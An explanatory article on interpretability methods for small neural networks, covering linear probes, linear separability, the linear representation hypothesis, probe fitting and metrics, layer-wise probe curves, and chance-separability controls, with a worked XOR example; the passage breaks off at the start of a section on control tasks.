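# Finding which concepts a small network's hidden layer encodes: linear probes, PCA and their limits

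## What it means for a hidden layer to encode a concept

A neural network is a function made of layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passes on a single number. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. The designer chooses the inputs and the intended outputs, while training determines what the hidden units compute. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out what they compute after training. One of its basic questions is whether a given hidden layer encodes a given concept. A concept is any property of the input that a person can label, such as "mentions a country" or "shows a cat".

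Researchers were studying this question before modern deep learning, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Geoffrey Hinton showed in 1986 that networks can learn representations spread over many units. In 1991 Jeffrey Elman applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a cloud of points varies most, to the hidden states of a small recurrent network as it processed sentences word by word. Between 2016 and 2019 researchers trained many classifiers on hidden layers to test for properties such as syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length. It is harder to determine what a classifier's success shows about the network.

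### A forward pass, and the space it happens in

Take a feed-forward network, in which numbers move only from input to output, with two inputs, two hidden units and one output unit:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2)$$
$$h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$
$$y = \sigma(10h_1 - 20h_2 - 5), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The hidden units apply the ReLU function (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The output unit applies the sigmoid function σ, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The hidden layer comes from Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville's textbook *Deep Learning*, and Cinar and Gaussier (2017) go through it in their lecture slides, *Introduction to RNN & Backpropagation*. The textbook's output unit computes $h_1 - 2h_2$ without a sigmoid. The larger weights and the −5 used here adapt that sum for use with a sigmoid.

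For the input (1, 1), the first hidden unit outputs max(0, 2) = 2 and the second outputs max(0, 1) = 1. The output unit's sum is 20 − 20 − 5 = −5, so the forward pass ends with an output of σ(−5), which is about 0.007.

The numbers 2 and 1 are the hidden layer's activations for this input. Together they form the activation vector $h = (2, 1)$, a point in a plane with one axis per hidden unit. This plane is the layer's activation space. A layer of 50 units has a 50-dimensional activation space, which can't be drawn, but the arithmetic is the same.

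A direction in this space is a vector $w$, and the position of a point along it is the dot product $w \cdot h = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots$ (divided by the length of $w$, if distances matter). A hyperplane is the set of points where $w \cdot h + b = 0$. It is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a flat boundary in any number. Two sets of points are linearly separable if some choice of $w$ and $b$ makes $w \cdot h + b$ positive for every point in one set and negative for every point in the other. If the inputs with a concept are linearly separable from those without it, one direction and one threshold are enough to tell them apart.

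### XOR

The network above computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. As Ma (2025) points out in *Deep Learning Book 6.1*, the positive cases sit at diagonally opposite corners of a square, and no straight line separates them from the other two corners. A separating line would require $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$ to be positive at (0, 1) and (1, 0) and negative at (0, 0) and (1, 1). Adding the two positive values gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2b > 0$, but adding the two negative values gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2b < 0$, which is a contradiction. The university course chapter *The XOR Problem* describes XOR as the simplest Boolean function that a single-layer perceptron, a network with no hidden layer, cannot compute.

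With the hidden layer in place, the four inputs come out like this:

| Input | XOR | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $10h_1 - 20h_2 - 5$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5 | 0.007 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0.993 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0.993 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 1 | −5 | 0.007 |

The hidden layer maps the four corners to three points, and the line $h_1 - 2h_2 = 0.5$ separates (1, 0) from (0, 0) and (2, 1). The ReLU on the second unit makes this possible. Without it, input (0, 0) would map to (0, −1), and the three points would lie on one straight line with the positive one in the middle, so no straight line could separate it from the other two. The ReLU moves (0, −1) to (0, 0), so the points are no longer collinear.

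The concept "both inputs are 1" is linearly separable in the same layer, since $h_2 > 0.5$ picks it out, even though the network outputs something else. But the layer maps (0, 1) and (1, 0) to the same point, so no classifier, linear or nonlinear, can recover "the first input is 1" from these activations.

### Where linear separability is compulsory

A sigmoid output exceeds 0.5 exactly when its input, $w \cdot h + b$, exceeds zero. The output unit is therefore a linear classifier on the last hidden layer, with the hyperplane $w \cdot h + b = 0$ as its boundary. If a network labels 97% of some set of inputs correctly, that hyperplane already divides the last layer's points with 3% error, and the best possible hyperplane does at least as well. The network's accuracy therefore guarantees that the last hidden layer separates the labels the network was built to output, so finding this separation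 is not a discovery.

This constraint doesn't apply to earlier layers, because later layers can still transform their output nonlinearly. For example, the XOR inputs are not linearly separable, yet the network classifies all four correctly. In practice, features often become easier to extract with depth. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) cites Alain and Bengio's 2016 finding that linear classifiers could extract features such as the presence of cats or dogs increasingly well from deeper layers of vision models. This is an empirical trend, and an individual network may not follow it.

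Training rewards correct outputs, so even the last hidden layer need not keep concepts other than the output labels linearly separable. Another concept may be linearly separable there because it is a useful intermediate step, as "both inputs are 1" is for XOR.

The guarantee for the last layer also requires the output to be linear apart from its final squashing function. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, removed that condition and found that the hidden layer still encoded the answer linearly in some runs but not in others. They trained a two-layer transformer (the architecture of current language models) on division modulo 97, with a small nonlinear network in place of the usual linear output. It reached about 95% accuracy on held-out problems, while a separate linear classifier trained on the same hidden states reached about 20%. Guessing among 97 answers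 would give about 1%, so the linear classifier extracted some information about the answer but missed most of what the network used. In some runs with other random seeds, the vectors for the numbers formed a circle, and the linear classifier succeeded in exactly those runs.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Many researchers nonetheless hold the linear representation hypothesis, which predicts that networks store concepts as directions even in many cases where the architecture doesn't force them to. As Barez and colleagues state it, a concept corresponds to a direction $\phi$ in activation space such that the projection $\phi^\top h(x)$ approximately measures how strongly the concept is present in input $x$, and adding or subtracting a multiple of $\phi$ shifts the network's behaviour accordingly.

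People often leave open how many concepts this is supposed to cover. Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, separates two versions, using "feature" for the network's internal counterpart of a concept:

- The weak version holds that some or many of the features a network uses are directions.
- The strong version holds that all of them are, or the vast majority.

If the strong version is true, a layer's activation vector is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions, $h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,\phi_i$, and a complete list of those directions would describe everything the layer holds. If only the weak version is true and a search finds no direction for a concept, the concept may be absent or stored in some other form.

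The weak version has good support. Linear classifiers succeed on many concepts in many models, and pushing activations along single directions often changes behaviour in the expected way. No number of such successes proves the strong version, as Smith argues. A method that can only return directions will not find the exceptions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites work showing that the strong version is false for some models. In a later review of his own post, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident and that a title saying the hypothesis "is wrong" would have been better.

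His essay also raises a possibility that neither version covers. Borrowing from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he notes that a chess-playing system might move knights legally because its circuits and heuristics together produce that behaviour, without storing the rule in any single place. A network could then behave as if it had a concept even though no layer contained a variable for it.

A feature's "direction" can mean either of two vectors, which Garg and colleagues distinguish. They call features linearly represented if the activation vector $h$ is a sum $\sum_i z_i a_i$, where $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $a_i$ is the vector it contributes. They call a feature linearly accessible if some vector $b_i$ recovers its strength, so that $b_i \cdot h$ stays within a small error of $z_i$. The vectors $a_i$ and $b_i$ need not point the same way. In their two-dimensional example,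 "happy" contributes (1, 0) and "cat" contributes (1/2, √3/2). A text with both at strength 1 has the activation vector (1.5, 0.87). Its dot product with the "happy" vector is 1.5, which is too high because the "cat" vector adds 0.5. The vector (1, −1/√3) is orthogonal to the "cat" vector and gives the correct strength, 1.

Linear decoding also requires more units than unrestricted decoding. Suppose a layer must store $m$ features, of which at most $k$ are active at once. Classical results in compressed sensing show that a number of units proportional to $k\log(m/k)$ is enough if any decoding method is allowed. Garg and colleagues prove that linear decoding needs a number that grows at least as fast as $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log(m/k)$. A layer with many features relative to its number of units can therefore store them as a sum of directions and still have some that no linear classifier can detect.

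### An architectural argument for linear codes

The informal reason to expect a network to store features as directions is that a unit in the next layer begins by taking a weighted sum, so it can extract a linearly stored feature in one step, while a nonlinearly stored one takes longer. Saurez and colleagues try to show that transformers must store features as directions. They assume that each layer adds its output to a running vector, that information leaves this vector through linear maps (one inside the attention mechanism, which moves information between words, and one at the final output), and that the same parameters serve every position in the text. They also restrict the claim to features that occur in more than one context and whose value some linear map can recover.

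The proof is then short. Recoverability means that a fixed vector $w$ exists for which $w \cdot h(c)$ gives the feature's value in every context $c$. If two contexts have the same value, their activation vectors can differ only at right angles to $w$. Everything about the feature that matters to the linear map therefore lies along $w$, whatever the context. (The printed proof calls the split into relevant and irrelevant parts unique, which is true only if one defines the relevant part as the projection onto $w$.)

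The assumption of recoverability already contains most of the conclusion. The theorem describes the form of features that later parts of the model extract linearly, but it doesn't identify those features. Saurez and colleagues exclude features that act through nonlinear gating, such as the attention mechanism's selection of which words to draw on.

The argument is even weaker for a small ReLU network. For example, in a network that computes XOR with two hidden units, both units can take the same weighted sum of the inputs, $x_1 + x_2$, so the connection from input to hidden layer is linear. The sum is 0, 1 or 2, and XOR is true only when it is 1. The units apply different thresholds to this sum and the output combines the results, so the network computes XOR even though XOR is not linearly separable in the input layer.

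### Presence, form and use

Saying that a layer encodes a concept conflates three questions. The first is whether any method could recover the concept from the activations. The second is whether the concept is stored as a linear code or in some other form. The third is whether the rest of the network uses it.

A hidden layer can contain a concept in linear form without the network using it. For example, the XOR network could have a third hidden unit, $h_3 = \max(0, x_1)$, with an output weight of zero. The concept "the first input is 1" can then be read linearly from the layer, because $h_3 > 0.5$ exactly when it is true, but $h_3$ has no effect on the output. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. By that definition, $h_3$ would not be a feature.

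To test whether a layer's activations can predict a concept, researchers train a classifier, called a probe, on the frozen network's activations. A linear probe has a flat boundary, and a nonlinear probe has a curved one. To test how the activations affect the output, researchers use an intervention, which edits them during a forward pass. An ablation is an intervention that replaces part of the activation vector with an uninformative value, often zero. Ablating $h_3$ changes none of the four outputs, while ablating $h_2$ moves the output for (1, 1) from 0.007 to above 0.999.

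A probe on its own finds correlations, and Sharkey and colleagues recommend using it only to generate hypotheses, which interventions or other methods must then confirm. A probe also finds only the concepts someone thought to look for, because a person has to supply the labels.

### Why small networks

For the XOR network, we could write down every input, every activation and the effect of each edit. This isn't feasible for a language model with thousands of units per layer and endless possible inputs. In a small network, we can inspect the whole layer, and sometimes we know beforehand what it encodes. Sharkey and colleagues list handcrafting a network's weights and compiling a simple program into them as ways to get this ground truth. We can then check whether a method correctly identifies what the layer encodes.

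Small trained networks are less transparent than handcrafted ones. For example, a small transformer learned to do modular addition using a Fourier transform, a decomposition into waves, where a person might add and carry. Researchers understood this only in retrospect. Sharkey and colleagues also warn that methods developed by concentrating on toy models may fail in more realistic settings.

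## Testing linear separability with a probe

Fitting a linear probe takes a few lines of code, but choosing the examples takes more care. The probe will use anything in the activations that predicts the labels, even if it is unrelated to the concept.

### Choosing the examples

Suppose a small network sorts news sentences by topic, and we want to know whether its hidden layer encodes "mentions a country". We first need a labelling rule clear enough that two people would apply it the same way. For example, we have to decide whether "the French team" counts. Inconsistent labels limit the accuracy any probe can reach, and a single mislabelled sentence can make two separable sets inseparable.

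We then collect equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so that guessing gives 50% accuracy. If the concept is correlated with something else, a probe can still score higher by detecting that instead. For example, if 80% of the sentences that mention a country are about football, and only 20% of the others are, a probe that detects football gets 80% accuracy without any information about countries. We therefore balance the combinations as well, using 100 football sentences that mention a country and 100 that don't, then the same for sentences on other subjects. Detecting football now gives 50% accuracy. We can only remove the correlations we have thought of, so sentence length or capital letters might still predict the label.

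### Before or after the ReLU

The next step is to run every example through the network and save its activation vector. In a ReLU layer, we can save the vector before the ReLU, when each unit holds a weighted sum, or after it. This choice can determine whether the probe succeeds. In the XOR network, a linear probe for XOR fails before the ReLU and succeeds after it.

Weighted sums alone could not have made XOR linearly separable, so any gain in separability has to come from the activation function. If a hyperplane $w \cdot z + b = 0$ separates the points $z = Mx + c$, substituting $Mx + c$ for $z$ gives a hyperplane that separates the original points $x$. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* that an affine map (weighted sums plus constants) neither creates nor destroys linear separability, provided it never sends two different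 points to the same place.

The activation function can also undo a separation. If a unit's sum is −1 for inputs with the concept and −2 for inputs without it, a threshold can separate them before the ReLU, but the ReLU turns both values into 0. The next layer receives only the ReLU's output, so testing what later layers could extract linearly requires recording activations after the ReLU.

### Fitting the probe

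Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, give a complete recipe for the rest. They ran it on language models, but nothing in it depends on the size of the network:

1. Split the examples into a training part (about 64%), a validation part (16%) and a test part (20%), with the same proportion of positives in each.
2. Standardise each unit by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Compute both on the training part only, since otherwise information about the test examples leaks into the probe.
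3. Fit $w$ and $b$ on the training part by minimising the penalised logistic loss given below.
4. Repeat the fit for a range of penalty strengths (Gao and colleagues try 100), keep the one with the highest validation accuracy, and refit on the training and validation parts together.
5. Score the result on the test part.
6. Do all of this for every layer and for several random splits. Gao and colleagues use five.

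With labels $y_i$ equal to +1 or −1 and standardised activation vectors $h_i$, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot h_i+b)}\right)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The quantity $y_i(w \cdot h_i + b)$ is positive when the probe classifies example $i$ correctly, and it grows as the point moves further onto the correct side. A point on the boundary contributes log 2, about 0.69. A correctly classified point far from the boundary contributes almost nothing, and a misclassified point contributes more the further it is from the boundary. The second term, called a ridge penalty, keeps the weights small, and λ sets its strength.

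Without the penalty, the loss has no minimum when the training points are linearly separable. If a hyperplane makes every $y_i(w \cdot h_i + b)$ equal 1, the loss is 0.31. Multiplying $w$ and $b$ by 10 leaves the boundary unchanged but reduces the loss to 0.00005, and multiplying by 100 reduces it further. The weights would grow until the software stopped, and the penalty prevents this.

If we compare layers and report the best one, we should pick it by validation accuracy. The highest of many test scores is partly due to luck, so picking the layer by test score overstates the probe's accuracy.

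A random split can also put near-copies of one example in both the training and test sets. Gao and colleagues checked for this on two datasets, one of statements about cities and one of statements about various subjects (CounterFact), by keeping all statements about one city or subject in the same set. On CounterFact, their linear probe's lead over a nonlinear method fell from 1.94 percentage points under the ordinary random split to 0.01 under the grouped split. Accuracy did not drop, so the ordinary split hadn't inflated the scores here, but it had made the linear probe look better than the nonlinear method.

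We can also retrain a small network from different random seeds to see whether the probe's result changes. In Saurez and colleagues' modular-division transformers, a linear classifier recovered the answer in some training runs and failed in others.

### Exact separability

The recipe estimates how well a hyperplane fitted to some examples will classify new ones. Whether a given finite sample is linearly separable is a different question, and it has a definite answer. The sample is separable if some $w$ and $b$ satisfy

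$$y_i(w\cdot h_i+b)\ge 1 \quad\text{for every } i$$

The 1 is a convention, because if a hyperplane puts every point strictly on its correct side, we can multiply $w$ and $b$ by a large enough number to make every left-hand side at least 1. Since the conditions are linear in $w$ and $b$, a linear-programming solver can find a solution or show that none exists.

Two finite sets are linearly separable exactly when their convex hulls, the smallest convex shapes that contain them, do not intersect. *Sparsity-Probe* (Ben-Shaul and Dekel, 2021) uses this as its definition. For the XOR inputs, the hull of the positive points is the segment from (0, 1) to (1, 0), and the hull of the negative points is the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Both segments contain (0.5, 0.5), so no line can separate the positive points from the negative ones.

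Two older methods also look for a separating hyperplane. A hard-margin support vector machine (SVM) minimises $\frac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ under the same conditions to find the hyperplane with the widest gap between the classes. The perceptron algorithm goes through the points one at a time and adjusts $w$ whenever one is misclassified. It is guaranteed to finish if the points are separable, but the number of steps isn't known in advance. A perceptron that is still running therefore doesn't show whether the points are separable, as Hajnal (2025) points out in *On Linear Separability of the MNIST Handwritten Digits Dataset*.

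Hajnal used linear programming to test whether the digits in MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits, are linearly separable using their raw pixels. Papers and informal sources had given conflicting answers. In the training set of 60,000 images, he found that 38 of the 45 pairs of digits are separable. The exceptions are 2–3, 2–8, 3–5, 3–8, 4–9, 5–8 and 7–9. No digit is separable from the other nine together. Testing each pair took under 25 seconds on an ordinary processor, so the test is fast enough to run on every layer of a small network.

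### Why zero training error says little

Hajnal also ran the tests on MNIST's separate test set, which has 10,000 images. All 45 pairs of digits are separable in this set, and seven of the ten digits are separable from the rest. He attributes the difference to the smaller sample. Each added point is another condition for $w$ and $b$ to satisfy, so adding points can make separable classes inseparable but not the reverse. Classes that are separable in one sample may therefore be inseparable in a larger one from the same source.

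Hidden layers make this worse, because they often have many units and researchers often have few labelled examples. Gao and colleagues tested six datasets at 28 layers each, using a linear SVM with a large penalty for errors. The SVM reached zero training error in 152 of the 168 cases, and a perceptron limited to 2,000 passes did so in 144. They call the result a diagnostic signal and not a certificate, because the solver often gave warnings that it had not converged. The 152 successes are hard to dispute, though, since a hyperplane that classifies every point correctly proves that the classes are linearly separable. In the other 16 cases, a better solver might have found such a hyperplane.

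For the dataset called Common, 24 of the 28 layers were linearly separable on the training data, but a tuned probe reached only about 72% to 75% accuracy on held-out examples at the best layer of each of six models. With enough units, a probe can separate even arbitrary labels, so the next section covers controls.

One mislabelled example can make a sample linearly inseparable even though the probe classifies 99% of new examples correctly. Held-out accuracy is therefore usually better evidence of whether a layer encodes a concept than an exact test of separability. The exact test is most useful when a network has so few possible inputs that we can test them all, as with the XOR network, because no new example can then change the result.

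### Accuracy, AUC and loss

Accuracy is easy to understand, but it is also easy to misread when the classes are unequal. If 100 of 1,000 test examples mention a country, a probe that always answers "no" has 90% accuracy. The table compares three simple probes on these examples. Each probe gives one probability to every positive example and one to every negative example, and a probability above 0.5 counts as "yes".

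| Probability given to positives | Probability given to negatives | Accuracy | AUC | Average logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 90% | 0.5 | 0.325 |
| 0.40 | 0.05 | 90% | 1.0 | 0.138 |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 100% | 1.0 | 0.057 |

AUC is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. It depends only on the order of the scores, which makes it a suitable measure of whether one direction orders the examples by the concept. A probe that gives every example a score of 0.10 has an AUC of 0.5. A probe that ranks every positive example above every negative one has an AUC of 1, even if none of its scores reaches the classification threshold of 0.5.

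A probe can have a high AUC and still raise many false alarms. Suppose the test set has 100 positives and 900 negatives, and the probe scores 90 of the negatives above every positive and the other 810 below. Its AUC is 0.9, but any threshold low enough to catch all the positives also flags those 90 negatives, so at least 47% of the examples it flags are wrong.

The logistic loss (without the penalty term) also depends on the predicted probabilities, so it penalises a probe for being confident and wrong. It can still distinguish layers when accuracy and AUC are both near their maximum. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), linear probes had an AUC close to 1 at most layers of four language models, while their calibration error, the gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, was high in the lower layers and fell towards the middle. The disadvantage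 of the loss is that we need a baseline to interpret it. For example, a loss of 0.138 is good for a 90/10 split, where always predicting the base rate gives 0.325.

Probe accuracy often reaches a ceiling in trained networks. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) reports probes for 164 concepts in a language model at many points in its training. Median accuracy was 0.653 before training and 0.998 at the first checkpoint after training began, so it could show almost no later change. AUC had the same limitation. The probes' median margin, a continuous measure of how far apart the classes lie, still changed, from 13.8 early in training to 16.5 later and 14.8 at the end.

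A sensible default for a small network is to balance the classes and report held-out accuracy and AUC, adding the loss when comparing layers where both scores are near their maximum.

### The layer-by-layer curve

Plotting a probe's score against depth goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They attached a separate linear classifier to each layer and trained it to predict the network's own output classes without changing the network's weights. Fitting such a classifier is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, and they could therefore treat each probe's error as a property of the layer.

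A layer computes its activations from the previous layer's, so it cannot contain more information about the correct answer than the previous layer did. Later layers still give better linear classification because a linear probe measures how accessible the information is. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion beside a printout of an image file's raw bytes. The printout contains more information, but nobody could quickly recognise a lion from it.

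Their small example was an MNIST network with two convolutional layers (which apply the same small filter at every position of the image) and two fully connected layers. They placed probes before and after every convolution, activation function and pooling step. After training, test error fell from each probe to the next, except for a minor rise at the weighted sums of the first fully connected layer, before its ReLU.

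Even in the untrained network, with random weights, the same probes' test error fell from 8% on the pixels to 2% as the images passed through the layers, and the largest improvement came at the first ReLU. A probe's 98% accuracy on a trained layer is therefore evidence that training produced the representation only if the same probe does worse on an untrained copy. *Calibrated concept profiles* reports only 0.653 for its untrained model, so the comparison favours training there. Hajnal found that no MNIST digit is perfectly linearly separable from the rest by its pixels, but the 8% starting error shows that a linear classifier still identifies most digit images correctly.

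The drop in probe error at the first ReLU fits the theorem of Wei and colleagues, since only a nonlinear step can give a linear probe new boundaries. In the trained network, the error also falls across convolutions. A convolution is an affine map, so any boundary a linear probe can draw after it could already be drawn before it. The error must fall there because the convolution rearranges the features so that a probe trained on limited data, with early stopping, finds a better boundary. A drop in probe error from one layer to the next can therefore mean that the concept has become linearly separable or only that the separation has become easier to learn.

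Alain and Bengio then probed ResNet-50, a much deeper network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. The probes' validation error fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.94 after the first block and 0.31 after the last, with one small rise from 0.76 to 0.77 along the way. To keep the probes small, they reduced each channel (the outputs of one filter across the image) to a single number. The number of channels grows from 256 to 2,048 with depth, so the deeper probes had more features, which probably exaggerates the drop in error. But error also fell within each group of layers with the same number of channels, for example from 0.77 to 0.51 across the six blocks with 1,024, so the extra features don't fully explain the trend.

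They also used the curve to find faults. They built a deliberately excessive 128-layer network for MNIST and added a connection that bypassed the first half. The network trained successfully, but the probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the bypassed layers, a fault that could not be seen in the training loss.

### When the curve goes flat or falls

Alain and Bengio found the regularity of their curves surprising, because the training objective directly rewards linear separability only at the last layer. Later work found many less regular curves.

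In large enough image classifiers, probe accuracy often levels off well before the last layer. Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, trained a 13-layer feed-forward network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A probe at layer 4 reached 95% of the network's final accuracy, and one at layer 5 reached 98%. They call the remaining layers the tunnel. Making the network deeper lengthened the tunnel and left the earlier part unchanged.

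The tunnel layers still compress the representation, until it varies in only about as many dimensions as there are classes. When Masarczyk and colleagues reset the tunnel weights of another network, VGG-19, to their values before training, its performance deteriorated significantly. The compression also affects what other information the layers contain. They trained probes on the same networks to recognise ten classes of photographs that the networks had never learned. In most experiments, these probes did best at the last layer before the tunnel and then got worse. Probe accuracy can therefore stay flat through the tunnel for one concept and fall for another in the same network.

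Probe accuracy also tends to level off in earlier layers for broad concepts than for narrow ones. Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, probed a 152-layer ResNet for 300 categories and for the coarser distinction between animals and objects. Accuracy on animals and objects stopped improving around layer 124, while accuracy on the 300 categories kept rising to the end of the network. In a vision transformer, accuracy levelled off around block 11 for the coarse distinction and around block 18 for the fine categories. Doimo notes that once accuracy has levelled off, the probe can't distinguish between later layers.

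Probe accuracy on the network's own task sometimes falls with depth as well. *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* (2026) studies networks built from logic gates instead of weighted sums. With random wiring, probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 gradually declined after the early layers. When a redesign gave every layer direct access to the original input, accuracy rose steadily instead. For concepts other than the network's own output, a linear probe's score can even collapse at one layer and recover at a later one, as a later example shows.

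Researchers often summarise a curve of probe performance across layers by naming the best layer, which only makes sense if the curve has a clear peak. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports peaks for nonlinear probes between 40% and 90% of the way through several language models. On a synthetic benchmark, however, AUC reached 1.000 at several consecutive late layers, so the choice of a best layer among them was arbitrary. Publishing the whole curve, with the variation between seeds, is safer than naming a single layer.

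### Reading the weights as a direction

A fitted probe also gives a direction for the concept. Its score is $w \cdot h + b$, so moving a point along $w$ raises the score faster than moving it the same distance in any other direction. If we standardised the activations before fitting, we convert back by dividing each weight $w_j$ by its unit's standard deviation $s_j$. Dividing the resulting vector by its length gives a concept direction of length 1 in the original activation space.

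When units are correlated, we can't interpret each unit's weight in this direction on its own. Suppose two units always output the same value. The weights (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) give identical scores on every input. The ridge penalty favors (1, 1) because its squared length is 2, while that of the other two is 4. If the units are only nearly identical, small random variations in the sample affect how the weight is divided between them.

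Correlation between units can also lead a probe to give a large weight to a unit that carries no information about the concept. Suppose the first unit outputs $c + n$, where $c$ is the strength of the concept and $n$ is unrelated variation, and the second outputs only $n$. The weights (1, −1) recover $c$ exactly, because subtracting the second unit's output cancels $n$. The concept contributes the vector (1, 0) to the layer, which is 45 degrees away from the probe's direction. Garg and colleagues distinguish the vector a feature contributes from the vector that recovers its strength. A probe estimates the second, so it can measure the concept but does not necessarily show how the concept changes the activations.

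The penalty strength λ also changes the direction, so two researchers with the same network and examples can get different "concept directions" by using different penalties. As λ grows large, the weights shrink towards zero and their direction approaches the difference between the average positive and average negative activation vectors. As λ approaches zero on separable data, the direction approaches that of the hard-margin SVM, which depends only on the points closest to the boundary, so replacing a few of those points can turn the direction considerably.

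We can measure the instability by refitting the probe. Gao and colleagues dropped a random 20% of their training data, refitted the probe, and repeated this 20 times, then computed the cosine similarity between the resulting directions (1 for parallel, 0 for perpendicular). After averaging over layers, the median similarity across 18 combinations of model and dataset was 0.90 when they tuned the penalty on validation data and 0.81 (an angle of about 36 degrees) when they kept it at a preset value.

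The plain difference between class means gave a more stable direction on average than the tuned probe, but as a classifier it was about seven percentage points less accurate, averaged over layers. It ignores correlations between units, so in the example with $c$ and $n$ it would return (1, 0) and leave the unrelated variation in the score.

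## Checking that a high probe score is not an artefact

A linear probe can score well on a layer even if training never taught the network the concept, for several reasons that each need their own check. The examples may be separable by luck, the probe may have memorised them, or the concept may already have been easy to read from the input. The probe may also have found a different concept that often occurs with the labelled one.

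### Chance separability

Suppose we label some points by tossing a coin for each one. In 1965, Thomas Cover worked out how often a hyperplane can separate the heads from the tails. Let $P$ be the number of points and $N$ the number of values the probe can adjust, which is one weight per unit plus the bias. The number of labellings that some hyperplane can produce is

$$C(P,N)=2\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\binom{P-1}{k}$$

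and there are $2^P$ labellings in total. The formula holds for points in general position, which means that they have no special alignments. In a plane, for example, no three points may lie on one line.

We can check the formula on XOR. The four corners of a square are in general position, and a line has two weights and a bias, so $C(4,3) = 2(1+3+3) = 14$. Of the 16 ways to label the corners, a line can produce all except XOR and its opposite.

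Dividing $C(P,N)$ by $2^P$ gives the probability that random labels are separable, which equals the probability of getting at most $N-1$ heads in $P-1$ tosses of a fair coin. A probe on a layer with 64 units has 65 adjustable values, so $N = 65$. With 65 points, there are 64 tosses, which can't produce more than 64 heads, so every labelling is separable. With 130 points, there are 129 tosses, and getting at most 64 heads is exactly as likely as getting 65 or more, so the probability is one half.

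| Points in a 64-unit layer | Probability that random labels are separable |
|---|---|
| 65 | 100% |
| 100 | 99.9% |
| 130 | 50% |
| 160 | 0.9% |
| 200 | less than 0.0001% |

We therefore learn nothing about this layer when a probe fits 100 training sentences without error. Testing the probe on held-out sentences solves most of the problem, because no probe can do better than chance on coin tosses that weren't in its training data.

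A probe can still score well by luck if the test set is small. A probe that guesses on 40 test examples gets at least 26 of them right (65%) about 4% of the time. If we try ten layers and the results are independent, the chance that at least one reaches 65% is about a third. To estimate how high a score luck could produce in a real experiment, we can shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure a few hundred times, including the choice of penalty and layer. The real score should be higher than nearly all of the shuffled ones.

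### Units that are almost always zero

The dimension in Cover's formula is that of the space the points occupy, which can be much smaller than the number of units. In a ReLU layer, a unit that outputs zero for every example adds no dimension. If 44 of the 64 units are always zero, the points lie in a 20-dimensional space and the probe has only 21 useful values to adjust. It can then separate random labels half the time at 42 points instead of 130.

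A unit that is almost always zero adds very little more. Suppose each of those 44 units is active for exactly one of 130 examples, a different one for each unit. The probe can then set each unit's weight to classify that example correctly without affecting any others. The remaining 20 units and the bias still have to separate the other 86 examples. With random labels, the probability that they can is less than one in a million.

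These rare units can also let the probe memorise training examples. If a unit is active for only one of 200 training examples, its standardised value for that example is about 14, while most standardised activations lie between −2 and 2. Even a small weight on this unit can then determine the probe's prediction for that example, so the ridge penalty does little to prevent memorisation. Dropping units that are active for only a handful of training examples avoids this.

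Some measures of dimension are misleading here because they give more weight to directions with more variance. Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, recorded a language model's activations while it evaluated nested Boolean expressions step by step. They computed one such measure, the participation ratio, $(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$, where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th PCA direction. If $k$ directions have equal variance and the others have none, the ratio is $k$. The ratio stayed around 10, although the model has thousands of units per layer.

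How many points a probe can separate by chance depends on the rank of the activation matrix after we subtract each unit's mean, so a participation ratio of 10 doesn't mean that random labels stop being separable at around 20 points. If 10 directions have a variance of 1 and another 1,000 have a variance of 0.001, the participation ratio is only 12, but the points still occupy 1,010 dimensions. A probe without a penalty can use all of them, and Cover's formula doesn't depend on how far the points spread in each direction.

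Chun and colleagues also measured separability without training a probe. They calculated the average number of random dimensions needed to keep the two classes linearly separable. By Cover's formula, 256 points with random labels need about 128 dimensions, so needing far fewer is evidence that the separation isn't luck. When they grouped the activations by the answer to one step of the expression, separability by this measure rose just before the model wrote that answer and then quickly fell. The accuracy of ordinary linear probes stayed high long afterwards, so it didn't show this quick drop.

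### Control tasks

A held-out test set doesn't protect against memorisation if the same items occur in both training and test data. Common words, for instance, appear in both, so a probe can learn a label for each word and then do well on new sentences. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure how well a probe can do this.

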